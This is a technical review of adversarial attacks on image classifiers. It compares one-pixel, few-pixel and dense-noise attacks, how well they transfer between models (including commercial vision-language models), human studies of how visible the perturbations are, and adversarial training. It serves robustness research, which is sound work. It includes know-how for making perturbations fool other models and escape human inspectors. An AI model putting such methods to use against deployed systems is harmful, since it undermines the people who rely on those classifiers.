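GreedyFool, a few-pixel attack from 2020 that uses the gradient to choose which pixels to add, has a setting κ for how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. He, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran it on ImageNet photographs against Inception v3 in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*. With κ = 0, it stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, having altered 0.11% of the pixels, or about 100. With κ = 15, it altered 0.67%, or about 600. The increase is partly because this version skips the final step that removes unnecessary pixels. A lead of 15 makes the wrong class about three million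 times as probable as the correct one. Changing less than 1% of the pixels can therefore move an image very far past the boundary of the model under attack.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Su and colleagues compare their one-pixel results on the original CIFAR-10 test images with those of two earlier attacks. The last column below gives the minimum lead from the formula, which also holds for averages.

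| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Success rate | Confidence in the wrong class | Average lead, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | Network in Network | 1 | 35.2% | 60% | 0.4 |
| One pixel | VGG | 1 | 31.4% | 54% | 0.1 |
| Local search | Network in Network | 33 | 97.9% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Local search | VGG | 30 | 98.0% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Fast gradient sign | Network in Network | 1,024 | 93.7% | 93% | 2.6 |
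| Fast gradient sign | VGG | 1,024 | 90.9% | 90% | 2.2 |

If the table's figures are accurate, attacks that change more pixels get further past the boundary. The one-pixel attack failed on about two thirds of the natural images, so the table does not support its caption's conclusion that one pixel is enough for most of them.

The lower four rows come from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, who trained their own versions of the two networks. Their success rates are error rates over the whole test set, including the 16.5% and 19.8% of images that the networks already misclassified without an attack. Excluding those images makes little difference. If they stayed misclassified, the local search succeeded on 97.5% of the correctly classified images for both networks, and the fast gradient sign method on 92% and 89%.

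The size of the noise matters more. They used a budget of 0.2 on normalised inputs, the smallest value at which the dense method became competitive with their own. If they normalised in the usual way, dividing by the standard deviation of the training images, 0.2 corresponds to about 13/255, well above the commonly used 8/255. They also ran the method once for every possible label and kept the best result. Halving the noise reduced successes on Network in Network by around 10%.

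The attacks also differ in when they stop. The one-pixel attack and the local search both stopped close to the point where the predicted label changed, while the fast gradient sign method always uses its full budget. The differences in the confidence column are therefore larger than the three budgets alone would produce.

The dense attack's high confidence also depended on the network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained second versions of the networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. On this version of Network in Network, dense noise produced an error rate of 71% with 55% confidence, compared with 47% confidence for the local search. On VGG, the dense method found no adversarial images, while the local search produced an error rate of 97.5% with 74% confidence. Repeated gradient steps fool standard networks on almost every image, so the dense method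 probably failed on VGG because it takes only one step.

Changing one pixel can sometimes raise confidence in the wrong class well above 60%. On the altered Kaggle copy of CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues let each search run until confidence in the chosen class had passed 50%, and the average confidence was 65% to 79%. For one photograph of a dog, they found one-pixel changes that produced each of the nine other classes with close to 100% confidence. They describe such images as rare.

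### Low confidence on ImageNet

After the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, the wrong class had an average confidence of only 22.9%. The search was designed only to lower the probability of the correct class, and it stopped once that probability fell below 5%. Su and colleagues describe the output as nearly uniform and give a confidence of 5.53% in their text, which doesn't match their table. Both figures are far above the 0.1% that a uniform output would give each of the 1,000 classes.

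A wrong class with 23% confidence can also have a substantial lead. If the correct class has fallen to 5%, the wrong class leads by ln(23/5), or about 1.5, which is more than the guaranteed minimum for either the one-pixel attack or the local search on CIFAR-10. The lower confidence on ImageNet (23%, compared with 60% on CIFAR-10) therefore doesn't show that the ImageNet attacks went less far past the boundary.

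Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's other attacks also produced lower confidence on ImageNet. On four VGG networks, their local search changed about 200 to 280 pixels and reached 28% to 30% confidence, while dense noise reached 48% to 52%.

### Reaching a chosen class

Su and colleagues tried to get each CIFAR-10 image misclassified as each of the other nine classes. The last column is nine times the success rate.

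| Test images | Pixels changed | Attempts that reached the chosen class | Classes reached per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3.6–6.0% | 0.3–0.5 |
| Kaggle copy | 1 | 17–23% | 1.5–2.1 |
| Kaggle copy | 3 | 40.6% | 3.7 |
| Kaggle copy | 5 | 44.0% | 4.0 |

When a one-pixel attack worked on an original image, it could usually move the image to only one or two wrong classes (1.4 to 1.8 on average). A longer search might find more, because the targeted search was limited to 15,000 evaluations, compared with 40,000 for the untargeted search.

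Changing three pixels let the Kaggle images reach far more classes than changing one. With five pixels, many images could each reach eight classes, but the step from three to five is harder to interpret because the paper's text and table conflict on whether the five-pixel test used the same network.

On ImageNet, changing a few hundred pixels can be enough to make a classifier choose a particular one of the 999 wrong classes. In tests by He and colleagues on Inception v3, GreedyFool succeeded on at least 99.9% of images whether the target was "vulture" or "bubble". It changed about 440 pixels for "vulture" and 375 for "bubble", around four times as many as for an arbitrary wrong answer. PGD₀, which may change about 500 pixels, failed on every image for both targets, so testing with a weak search can miss this vulnerability completely.

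Dense attacks can reliably make a network output a class the attacker chose if the attacker has the gradients. Carlini and Wagner used dense attacks to produce every target class they tried on standard networks. Targeted success therefore distinguishes one-pixel attacks from the rest, but not dense noise from changes to a few hundred well-placed pixels.

### Does the altered image fool a second model?

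An attacker without access to the target model can compute a perturbation on a different model, called the source, and hope that it transfers to the target. Going further past the source's boundary makes transfer more likely, because no two models have exactly the same boundary. Suppose the target's margin is always 0.5 higher than the source's. An altered image with a margin of −0.1 on the source has a margin of 0.4 on the target, which still classifies it correctly. An image with a margin of −2 on the source has a margin of −1.5 on the target, so both models misclassify it.

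When GreedyFool stopped as soon as Inception v3 misclassified an image, only 2.2% of the altered images also fooled ResNet-50. The figure rose to 15.1% when the attack continued until the wrong class led by κ = 15. For images altered to fool ResNet-50 and then tested on DenseNet-161, the same increase in κ raised the rate from 1.8% to 30.1%. Going further past the boundary helps, but most of these images still did not fool the second model despite a large lead on the first, so the direction of the change must matter as well as the distance.

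Modas argues that dense perturbations use more directions shared across networks, while sparse ones are more specific to each architecture. SparseFool's perturbations fooled a second ImageNet network on only 8% to 25% of images. Modas and colleagues found that these perturbations transferred better from larger networks to smaller ones.

He et al. compared dense and sparse changes at the same noise limit of 10/255. Their method trains a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for any image in a single pass. The source model in the table is Inception v3. The top row shows an earlier dense generator, and the other rows show versions of He et al.'s generator with increasing pressure to change fewer pixels.

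| Pixels changed | Inception v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 83.8% |
| 39.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 76.8% |
| 27.5% | 97.8% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 54.3% |
| 14.5% | 87.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 29.0% |
| 8.0% | 71.4% | 32.8% | 36.0% | 20.6% |

When the attack changes 28% of the pixels instead of 39%, its success on the source model hardly changes, but its success on DenseNet-161 drops by more than 22 percentage points. He and colleagues concluded that dense attacks change many pixels unnecessarily. That is fair for the 39% version, although it still changes tens of thousands of pixels.

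Newer sparse attacks have the same difficulty. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) changed about 10% of the pixels by up to 10/255, with ResNet-50 as the source model. GPG, published earlier in 2026, trains a generator to imitate perturbations from projected gradient descent. Song and Jung add a step that adjusts the penalty on changed pixels after each round of training, depending on whether the share of pixels the generator changes is above or below the 10% target.

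| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Average of five convolutional networks | Average of five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| GPG | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG with density feedback | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

The attacks that work best on the source model, the one used to create them, are the least effective on other models. Transformers are especially hard to fool when the source model is a convolutional network, even when using the best method in the comparison.

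The generators' advantage depends partly on how strictly the budget applies. They meet the 10% target only on average, and more than 60% of GPG's perturbations exceeded it. When Song and Jung counted those as failures, GPG's average over the ten networks was 8.0%, below Sparse-PGD's 13.6%. The best result under this rule was 15.7%, from He and colleagues' generator with density feedback.

Some sparse changes transfer much better. With no limit on colour, He and colleagues' generator altered about 410 pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 64% of images and VGG-16 on 86%, compared with 61% on the source network it was trained against. Transfer rates therefore depend on more than how far an image gets past the boundary, since some networks are easier to fool. Training one generator on many images also mattered. When He and colleagues fitted a separate generator to each image, success rose to 87% on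 the source network but fell to 44% on ResNet-50.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) reports a similar benefit from using many images. The attack computes one pattern that must work on all images, so the pattern can't depend on the quirks of a single image. It changes at most 5% of the pixels and fools most of the ten tested architectures at least half the time. The patterns also transferred well between networks.

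On CIFAR-10, few-pixel changes keep more of their success when tried on a different network. Zhong and Liu computed 20-pixel changes on a standard ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG11. Depending on the version of Sparse-PGD, the changes fooled the ResNet-18 on 51% to 53% of images and the VGG11 on 48% to 57%. When the changes were computed on the VGG11 instead, success fell from 58–65% on that network to 40–44% on the ResNet-18. None of these transfer tests included one-pixel changes.

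An attack aimed at a specific label is even less likely to transfer to another model. GreedyFool's images targeting "vulture" and "bubble" almost always worked on Inception v3, but three other classifiers gave the target label at most 0.16% of the time. With the generator from He and colleagues, the rate was 4% to 10% for "bubble" and at most 0.4% for "vulture".

The attack by Zhao and colleagues showed that dense noise can do this even on current commercial models. With noise limited to 16/255, adding two more open models to the four used as sources raised its success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. But at the same limit, an older dense attack that used a single source model succeeded on at most 5% of pairs against any of the six commercial models. Dense noise alone therefore can't explain the contrast with GreedyFool, which also had only one source.

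## Which of these changes do people notice?

People often miss slight noise on every pixel, even when it is strong enough to fool a standard classifier. A few changed pixels are probably easier to see, but the evidence for that is less direct. What people notice also depends on the task. In some experiments, they compare a picture with its original. In others, they try to spot an altered picture without seeing the original, or researchers test whether the change affects what they think the picture shows.

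### Raising a change until someone sees it

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that observers report seeing. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants recruited online started from the unaltered photograph and pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time. They could also undo steps, and they submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different.

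Each participant saw ten kinds of change on each photograph. Eight of the changes moved a fixed set of colour values towards mid-grey, all by the same number of levels, up to 128. The other two added noise computed with the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. Four extra trials tested participants' attention with a picture that stayed the same for 19 steps and then suddenly became very noisy. Of 68 participants, 42 submitted within two steps of that point all four times, and the analysis includes only those 42.

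| Change | Colour values changed | Median threshold, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| One red value | 1 | Many participants saw nothing even at 128 |
| Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 (panda), 62 (cat) |
| Scattered pixels, all three channels | 288, in 96 pixels | 31 (panda) |
| Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 (cat) |
| Block of 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 (cat) |
| Block of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 (panda), 12 (cat) |
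| Whole picture, towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 9.5 (panda), 8.5 (macaw) |
| Fast gradient sign noise | Nearly all | About 4 (panda) |
| Projected gradient descent noise | Nearly all | About 2 (macaw) |

The figures for the noise and the macaw come from dividing the total sizes that Sen and colleagues report evenly over all colour values.

Participants noticed noise at less than half the strength at which they noticed a shift of the whole picture towards mid-grey. The shift mostly lowers the contrast and changes neighbouring pixels in similar ways, while noise adds a fine pattern.

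Standard classifiers are more sensitive than the participants were. Even a one-step attack at 2 levels makes these classifiers misclassify most ImageNet photographs. The participants needed 2 to 4 levels to notice a change, although they knew one was coming and could return to the original at any time.

### Why no norm measures visibility

Researchers usually choose a norm without checking it against human vision. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 well-cited papers and found that 27 used norms. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and half used norms because earlier papers had.

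If a norm measured visibility, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would be the same distance from the original. For a change that moves s colour values by a levels each, that distance is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

The count of changed values fails this test because a change to 288 values has the same count at 1 level as at 100, but people see only the stronger one. The sum of changes also fails. On the panda, the just-noticeable noise had a total of 1,068,581 levels, about 120 times the 8,928 levels for scattered pixels. Euclidean length fails on the macaw, where it was 1,049 for the noise and 4,402 for the shift of the whole picture. The largest change to any value fails on the cat, where it was 35 levels for the small block but only 12 for the large one.

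Some other value of p might still work, so Sen and colleagues compared changes to equal numbers of colour values. The factor $s^{1/p}$ is then the same for both changes, so their thresholds should match for any p. But on the cat, 288 scattered red values had to change by 62 levels before participants noticed, compared with only 37 levels when the values were around the eyes. If the two kinds of change were equally visible, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

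The panda results also support this. Participants noticed changes to all three channels of 96 pixels at 31 levels, but noticed changes to only the red channel of 288 pixels at 57.5 levels. Norms don't measure how the channels combine within a pixel, where the changes are, or what surrounds them.

In the panda image, participants noticed a shift of the large central block at 6 levels but a shift of the whole picture, which includes that block, only at 9.5. Under any norm with a finite p, the threshold should instead be lower for the whole picture, because more values change. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black-and-white animal.

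### What the best-fitting norm implies for one pixel

Sen and colleagues also looked for the measure that best matched what people notice. For each measure, they divided the size of every just-noticeable change by the size of the photograph's own pixel values, then calculated how much the results varied across participants and kinds of change. The results varied least with the ℓ3 norm, which cubes the size of the change to each pixel value, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

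ℓ3 fits best because visibility grows slowly with the number of changed values. The large block on the panda has 106 times as many values as the 96 scattered pixels, and its threshold is about 5 times lower. ℓ3 predicts a factor of 4.7, ℓ2 predicts 10, ℓ1 predicts 106, and ℓ∞ predicts no difference. Tanay and Griffin noted in 2016 that what people see depends on the number of changed pixels as well as the largest change.

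The fit is still rough. Among the five panda changes in the table with a median threshold, the largest is 3.3 times the smallest in ℓ3, compared with 9 times in ℓ2, 14 times in ℓ∞ and 285 times in ℓ1.

With that caution, ℓ3 allows a rough comparison between repainted pixels and noise. Turning one pixel from black to white moves three values by 255 levels each, and noise of a levels moves all 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 picture. The two have the same ℓ3 size when

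$$255 \times 3^{1/3} = a \times 268{,}203^{1/3}$$

The left side is 368 and the cube root on the right is 64.5, so a = 5.7. By this measure, one fully flipped pixel is as visible as noise of about 6 levels on every value. Fifty flipped pixels have an ℓ3 size of 1,355, which matches noise of about 21 levels.

The median thresholds for noticing a change to the panda image range from 188 to 613 in ℓ3. A single flipped pixel would therefore be close to the threshold, and fifty would be well above it. Changing one red value by 128 levels has an ℓ3 size of only 128, which is consistent with many participants never seeing it.

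The formula's estimate for a fully flipped pixel is an extrapolation, because the experiment's strongest change to a single pixel moved one channel only about halfway across its range. An isolated white dot on a dark background may be much easier to see than the formula predicts, and the same dot in gravel or foliage may be much harder to see.

The same calculation can roughly estimate how visible successful attacks are. For the median ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, repainting at most 20 pixels is enough to fool a standard network. Those 20 pixels correspond to noise of 19 levels if they are all fully flipped, or 9 levels if they start at mid-grey. Dense noise needs at most 2 levels, so it should be much less visible.

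A pixel matters much more in a small picture. In a 32 by 32 image, one flipped pixel has the same ℓ3 size as noise of 25 levels on every pixel. The one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 moved each channel by an average of 123 to 145 levels, equivalent to noise of about 12 to 14 levels on every pixel.

If a 32 by 32 image is enlarged to the width of Sen and colleagues' photographs, each original pixel covers about 87 screen pixels. That is close to the 96 pixels in the small block, which participants noticed on the cat at 35 levels. The average change in a one-pixel attack is about four times as strong, so someone who can compare the altered image with its original should usually see the change, although the coarse squares of the enlarged image may partly hide it.

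### Noticing noise at a glance, or without the original

Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment could take as long as they liked, but Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave people much less time. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same or different. Each pair was either an ImageNet photograph and an altered version of it, or two identical pictures. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical pictures different 4% of the time.

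Two newer studies showed people one picture at a time and asked whether it had been altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people to judge bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The participants first saw examples of unaltered, slightly altered and strongly altered pictures. They then judged 50 images, five versions each of ten photographs, ranging from no noise to noise of 8/255.

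In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested people on the noise they had used against commercial vision-language models. People judged 50 pictures, half of them altered, and the results are averages over ten groups.

| Noise limit | Laidlaw and colleagues: called different from the original | Redgrave and Czajka: flagged as altered | Zhao and colleagues: flagged as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Not tested | Almost never | Not tested |
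| 2/255 | 7% | Seldom | Not tested |
| 4/255 | 11% | More than half | Not tested |
| 8/255 | 39% | Over 80% | 27% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | Not tested | 42% |

At 8/255, the share of people who noticed the noise ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths, partly because the tasks differed. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had practised on examples, and four out of five of the pictures they saw were altered. They also saw the same bird repeatedly, so they could compare versions from memory. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants were shown the original, but only for a second.

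The noise also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues computed theirs against classifiers trained to resist attacks. Zhao and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 levels, but many changed by less, and the average change was about 6.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people also wrongly flagged 7% of clean pictures in the test at 8/255 and 2% in the test at 16/255. With these false alarms counted, they were right about 60% of the time at the lower limit and 70% at the higher one, compared with 50% for guessing.

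The bird study gives the clearest example of noise that fools a classifier but that people rarely notice. At 1/255, participants almost always missed the change, yet the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. Redgrave and Czajka argue that researchers should worry more about changes this small, because a human operator could catch many of the attacks at 8/255.

Attacks with the same limit on noise can differ in how visible they are. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255. They told participants that half the pictures were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from one called SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of the researchers' own method. Because participants had to pick exactly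 half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice each one unprompted.

SSA-CWA had a slightly larger average change and Euclidean length than AnyAttack, but people picked its pictures much less often. Something that neither norm measures must have made its pattern harder to see.

### Can a computed distance do better?

Sen and colleagues also tried three measures other than pixel norms. The first, earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of values into the other's. The second, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows. The third is the distance between the two pictures' representations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the network they had attacked.

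None of these was constant across the just-noticeable pictures either. Distances in the network's representation differed the most. By this measure, the macaw picture with just-noticeable scattered red pixels was 1.8 from the original, while the one with just-noticeable attack noise was 13.6 from it. This is expected because the noise was computed to change this network's output.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with another distance based on a network, called LPIPS. It compares outputs from several layers rather than only the last. At every location in a layer, the outputs are first scaled to length 1, and each layer is then scaled for its size. If φ(x) is the resulting list of numbers for picture x, the distance is

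$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

The distance was computed with AlexNet, which was not the classifier under attack. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who called the pictures different.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. LPIPS includes early layers, which respond to local patterns, and an attack on one classifier is less likely to distort another network's outputs. The correlation also uses averages for groups of pictures, while Sen and colleagues applied a much stricter test by requiring a constant threshold for individual photographs.

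However, the seven attacks added noise, shifted pixels slightly, altered colours or disturbed the picture's JPEG compression. None changed only a few pixels. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of dense change, but little evidence that it can compare dense noise with one bright pixel.

### When a change misleads people too

An altered picture can be obviously damaged and still show a recognisable cat. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter examined this difference between noticing damage and recognising the subject in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). According to Sen and colleagues, people in the study categorised altered thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could put two altered versions of a thumbnail in different categories even when both were equally far from the original in ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

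A fixed limit on the size of a change, measured in one of these norms, can therefore allow both harmless changes and changes that alter what the picture shows. If a change alters what the picture shows, a classifier may be right to change its answer.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for the closest pairs of images from different classes. One pair, a 7 and a 9, differed in 91 pixels and had a Euclidean distance of only 3.21. The early attack on digits could change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.25, which moves an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 7.0. The noisy 7 can therefore be more than twice as far from the original as the 9 is, although a person can still read it.

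Goodfellow preferred ℓ∞ because the 7 and the 9 differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel. A small ℓ∞ budget rules out such a change, but a budget of 91 pixels allows it. He also noted that ℓ0 and ℓ1 do better in other examples, so this comparison does not show which norm is best.

Sen and colleagues objected that tests asking people to categorize images don't measure what a human inspector would do. In a photograph of normal size, people notice an alteration long before they change their mind about what the photograph shows. An inspector who rejects suspicious pictures could therefore stop an attack even if it would never have led a person to mislabel the picture.

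### Hiding a few-pixel attack in busy areas

An isolated pixel stands out because its colour differs from its surroundings. Croce and Hein reduce that contrast by giving every pixel its own limit, based on how much the picture varies nearby. For each colour channel, they calculate the standard deviation of the pixel's value and its left and right neighbours, and then of the pixel's value and the neighbours above and below. They keep the smaller of the two and take its square root, which gives σ. Each channel's value x may then change to

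$$x' = (1 + \lambda \sigma)\, x, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda \le \kappa$$

The setting κ controls the overall strength. All three channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.5, with 0.4 to its left, 0.6 to its right, 0.45 above and 0.55 below. The standard deviations are 0.082 horizontally and 0.041 vertically, so σ is the square root of 0.041, or 0.20. With κ = 0.4, the red value can change by at most 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.04, about 10 levels. If the values above and below were also 0.5, σ would be zero and red could not change. The rule therefore limits changes in flat areas, such as clear sky, and along straight horizontal or vertical edges, where a small irregularity is easy to spot.

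Hiding the changes makes the attack weaker. CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's search without gradients, reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from about 88% to 2.2% when it could change ten pixels without restriction. When it could change 100 pixels, but only within the local limits, accuracy was still 52.4%. A version of PGD₀, which uses gradients, reduced accuracy to 27.6% under the same limits, but its changes are easier to notice because it always changes all 100 pixels, while CornerSearch mostly changes only a few.

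Croce and Hein illustrate the trade-off with an ImageNet-sized photograph. The unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, or about 20, and left clearly visible dots. The attack with local limits changed 2.7%, or about 1,350, and the result is hard to tell from the original. A third version also changed 2.7% but applied the same limit to every pixel, and its changes were still easy to see. They judged visibility from examples like this one and did not test it on observers.

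GreedyFool, the 2020 few-pixel attack, also avoids places where changes are easy to see. It learns a distortion map that marks where people are less sensitive to changes, according to Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. The attack can then weigh a pixel's effect on the classifier against how noticeable the change is likely to be.

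### Limiting the visible distance directly

Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that limit LPIPS instead of a norm. One of them, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, searches for an image x′ that minimises

$$m(x') + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The first term is the margin. The second is zero while the image is within the permitted distance ε and grows beyond that distance. If the result is too far from the original, the attack raises λ and tries again. Their other attack, perceptual projected gradient descent, uses LPIPS instead of a norm for both the step size and the limit.

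Because the same study tested visibility on people, it can set success against how often people noticed the change:

| Attack | Called different by people | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of at most 4 levels | 11% | 44% |
| Noise of at most 8 levels | 39% | 56% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent, medium limit | 9% | 69% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent, large limit | 25% | 92% |
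| Lagrangian perceptual attack, small limit | 14% | 77% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack, medium limit | 27% | 98% |

The attacks limited by LPIPS succeeded more often at similar or lower visibility. The comparison is not quite fair, because each attack faced a classifier trained to resist that attack, and some classifiers may have been weaker than others. But it is the only comparison of shaped attacks here that tests visibility on people.

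*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human perception to guide the search itself. An evolutionary search produces misclassified versions of road signs and CIFAR-10 images over several rounds, using people's judgements instead of a norm. This avoids the need for a formula, but people have to take part in every search.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An attacker can also make changes less scattered or less harsh by choosing a different norm for the budget. Under an ℓp budget, and as long as no colour reaches its limit, the best change to each value is, to first order, proportional to

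$$|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that value. If one value has twice the gradient of another, it should change twice as much when p is 2, four times as much when p is 1.5, and ten times as much when p is 1.3. As p approaches 1, nearly all of the change goes to the values with the largest gradients.

Duhme and colleagues tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine networks, including four transformers, and four collections of images. To make the attacks comparable, they set each budget so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to a third. They then scored the perturbations on sparsity (how unevenly the change is spread over the values) and on smoothness (how little the pattern changes when it is blurred or when each pixel is predicted from its neighbours). One of the two sparsity scores is the Hoyer measure. For a perturbation c with N values, it is

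$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1 / \|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

This measure equals 1 if only one value changes and 0 if all values change by the same amount. Unlike a count of changed values, it hardly responds to tiny changes spread across the picture.

Duhme and colleagues scored each value of p on two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. For each network and image collection, they then chose the p whose lowest score was highest. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, while for transformers they were usually 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more. Above about 1.4, the perturbations became less sparse without becoming much smoother.

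Surprisingly, the perturbations were sparsest near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. This may be partly because the researchers had to use a different algorithm at exactly p = 1, which produced less sparse perturbations than the main algorithm did at p = 1.01.

These scores describe the pattern, but nobody tested whether people find it harder to see. The study assumes that sparse and smooth changes are less noticeable. But if ℓ3 is the best rough guide to visibility, as Sen and colleagues' results suggest, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should limit the ℓ3 size. The formula then changes a value with twice the gradient only 1.4 times as much, which spreads the perturbation more evenly than an ℓ2 budget does and much more evenly than a budget with p between 1.3 and 1.5.

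## Does protection against one kind of attack help against the others?

Protection against one kind of attack usually helps a little against the others. On CIFAR-10, an attacker has to change about four times as many pixels to fool a model trained on noise across every pixel as to fool a standard one, but changing 20 pixels still works on more than nine images in ten. Training on scattered pixel changes protects much better against that kind of attack, but the model is still often fooled by changes to blocks of pixels.

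### Why training fits its own budget

Adversarial training solves two problems at once. Zhong and Liu write them as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x_i + \delta_i)$$

The inner problem is to attack each training image, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters θ to lower the loss J on the attacked images. The formula includes only images inside the budget, so it does not directly reward correct answers on images outside the budget.

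The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 exclude most changes that repaint a pixel. For example, turning a mid-grey pixel black exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the change has a Euclidean length of 0.87, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The usual ℓ1 budget of 12 includes every change to up to four pixels, because one pixel's three colour values can change by at most 3 in total.

Protection also depends on the attack used in training. Zhong and Liu trained one model against PGD₀, the few-pixel attack that computes a change to every pixel and then keeps only a few. With 20 changed pixels, the model classified 56.0% of images correctly under PGD₀ but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, their set of three stronger attacks. Training had mostly protected the model against PGD₀, which searches poorly for damaging changes.

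They then trained two models against their own attack, Sparse-PGD, with 20 steps per image. One used standard adversarial training. The other used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered images against keeping the model's outputs similar for the unaltered and attacked versions. During training, the attack could change 120 pixels, six times as many as in the test, because this ratio gave the best results.

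### Models trained on dense noise against free pixels

Models have become much better at resisting the noise they train on. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, still among the best results in the RobustBench ranking in 2025. A standard model gets almost every image wrong at that noise level.

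The next table shows the robust accuracy of differently trained models on CIFAR-10 under sparse-AutoAttack, where the attacker may repaint any pixels. The figures are from Zhong and Liu.

| Training | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 94% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Dense noise, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (four models) | 85–92% | 23–25% | 11–13% | 5–7% |
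| ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (four models) | 90–95% | 31–44% | 14–26% | 5–14% |
| ℓ1 budget of 12 (two models) | 76–81% | 43–46% | 28–29% | 17% |
| Few-pixel attacks (two models per budget) | 81–90% | 57% and 72% | 38% and 64% | 36% and 62% |

Training on ℓ∞ noise does help against 10-pixel attacks, where the standard model has almost no robust accuracy. A likely reason is that it lowers the total size of the gradient, so any attacker has less gradient to use. ℓ1 training helps more, as its budget would suggest, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary images more.

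The newer search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives similar results at 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 3.1% to 8.5% on five models trained on ℓ∞ noise and 6.4% to 11.8% on four trained with an ℓ2 budget. The two models trained on few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%. The standard network fell to 6.0% with only five changed pixels, so it took about four times as many to bring the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models down to roughly the same accuracy.

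Better protection against dense noise did not bring better protection against changes to a few pixels. Two of the five ℓ∞ models are wide networks with a robust accuracy of about 67% to 68% under dense noise in the RobustBench ranking, but their robust accuracy was 3.1% and 3.4% when the attack changed 20 pixels. Two smaller networks, with about 56% and 59% under dense noise, had 5.0% and 4.6% under the 20-pixel attack.

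On ImageNet, the same study found even less benefit for convolutional networks:

| Model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18 trained on noise | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, first version | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, second version | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT, a vision transformer, trained on noise | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

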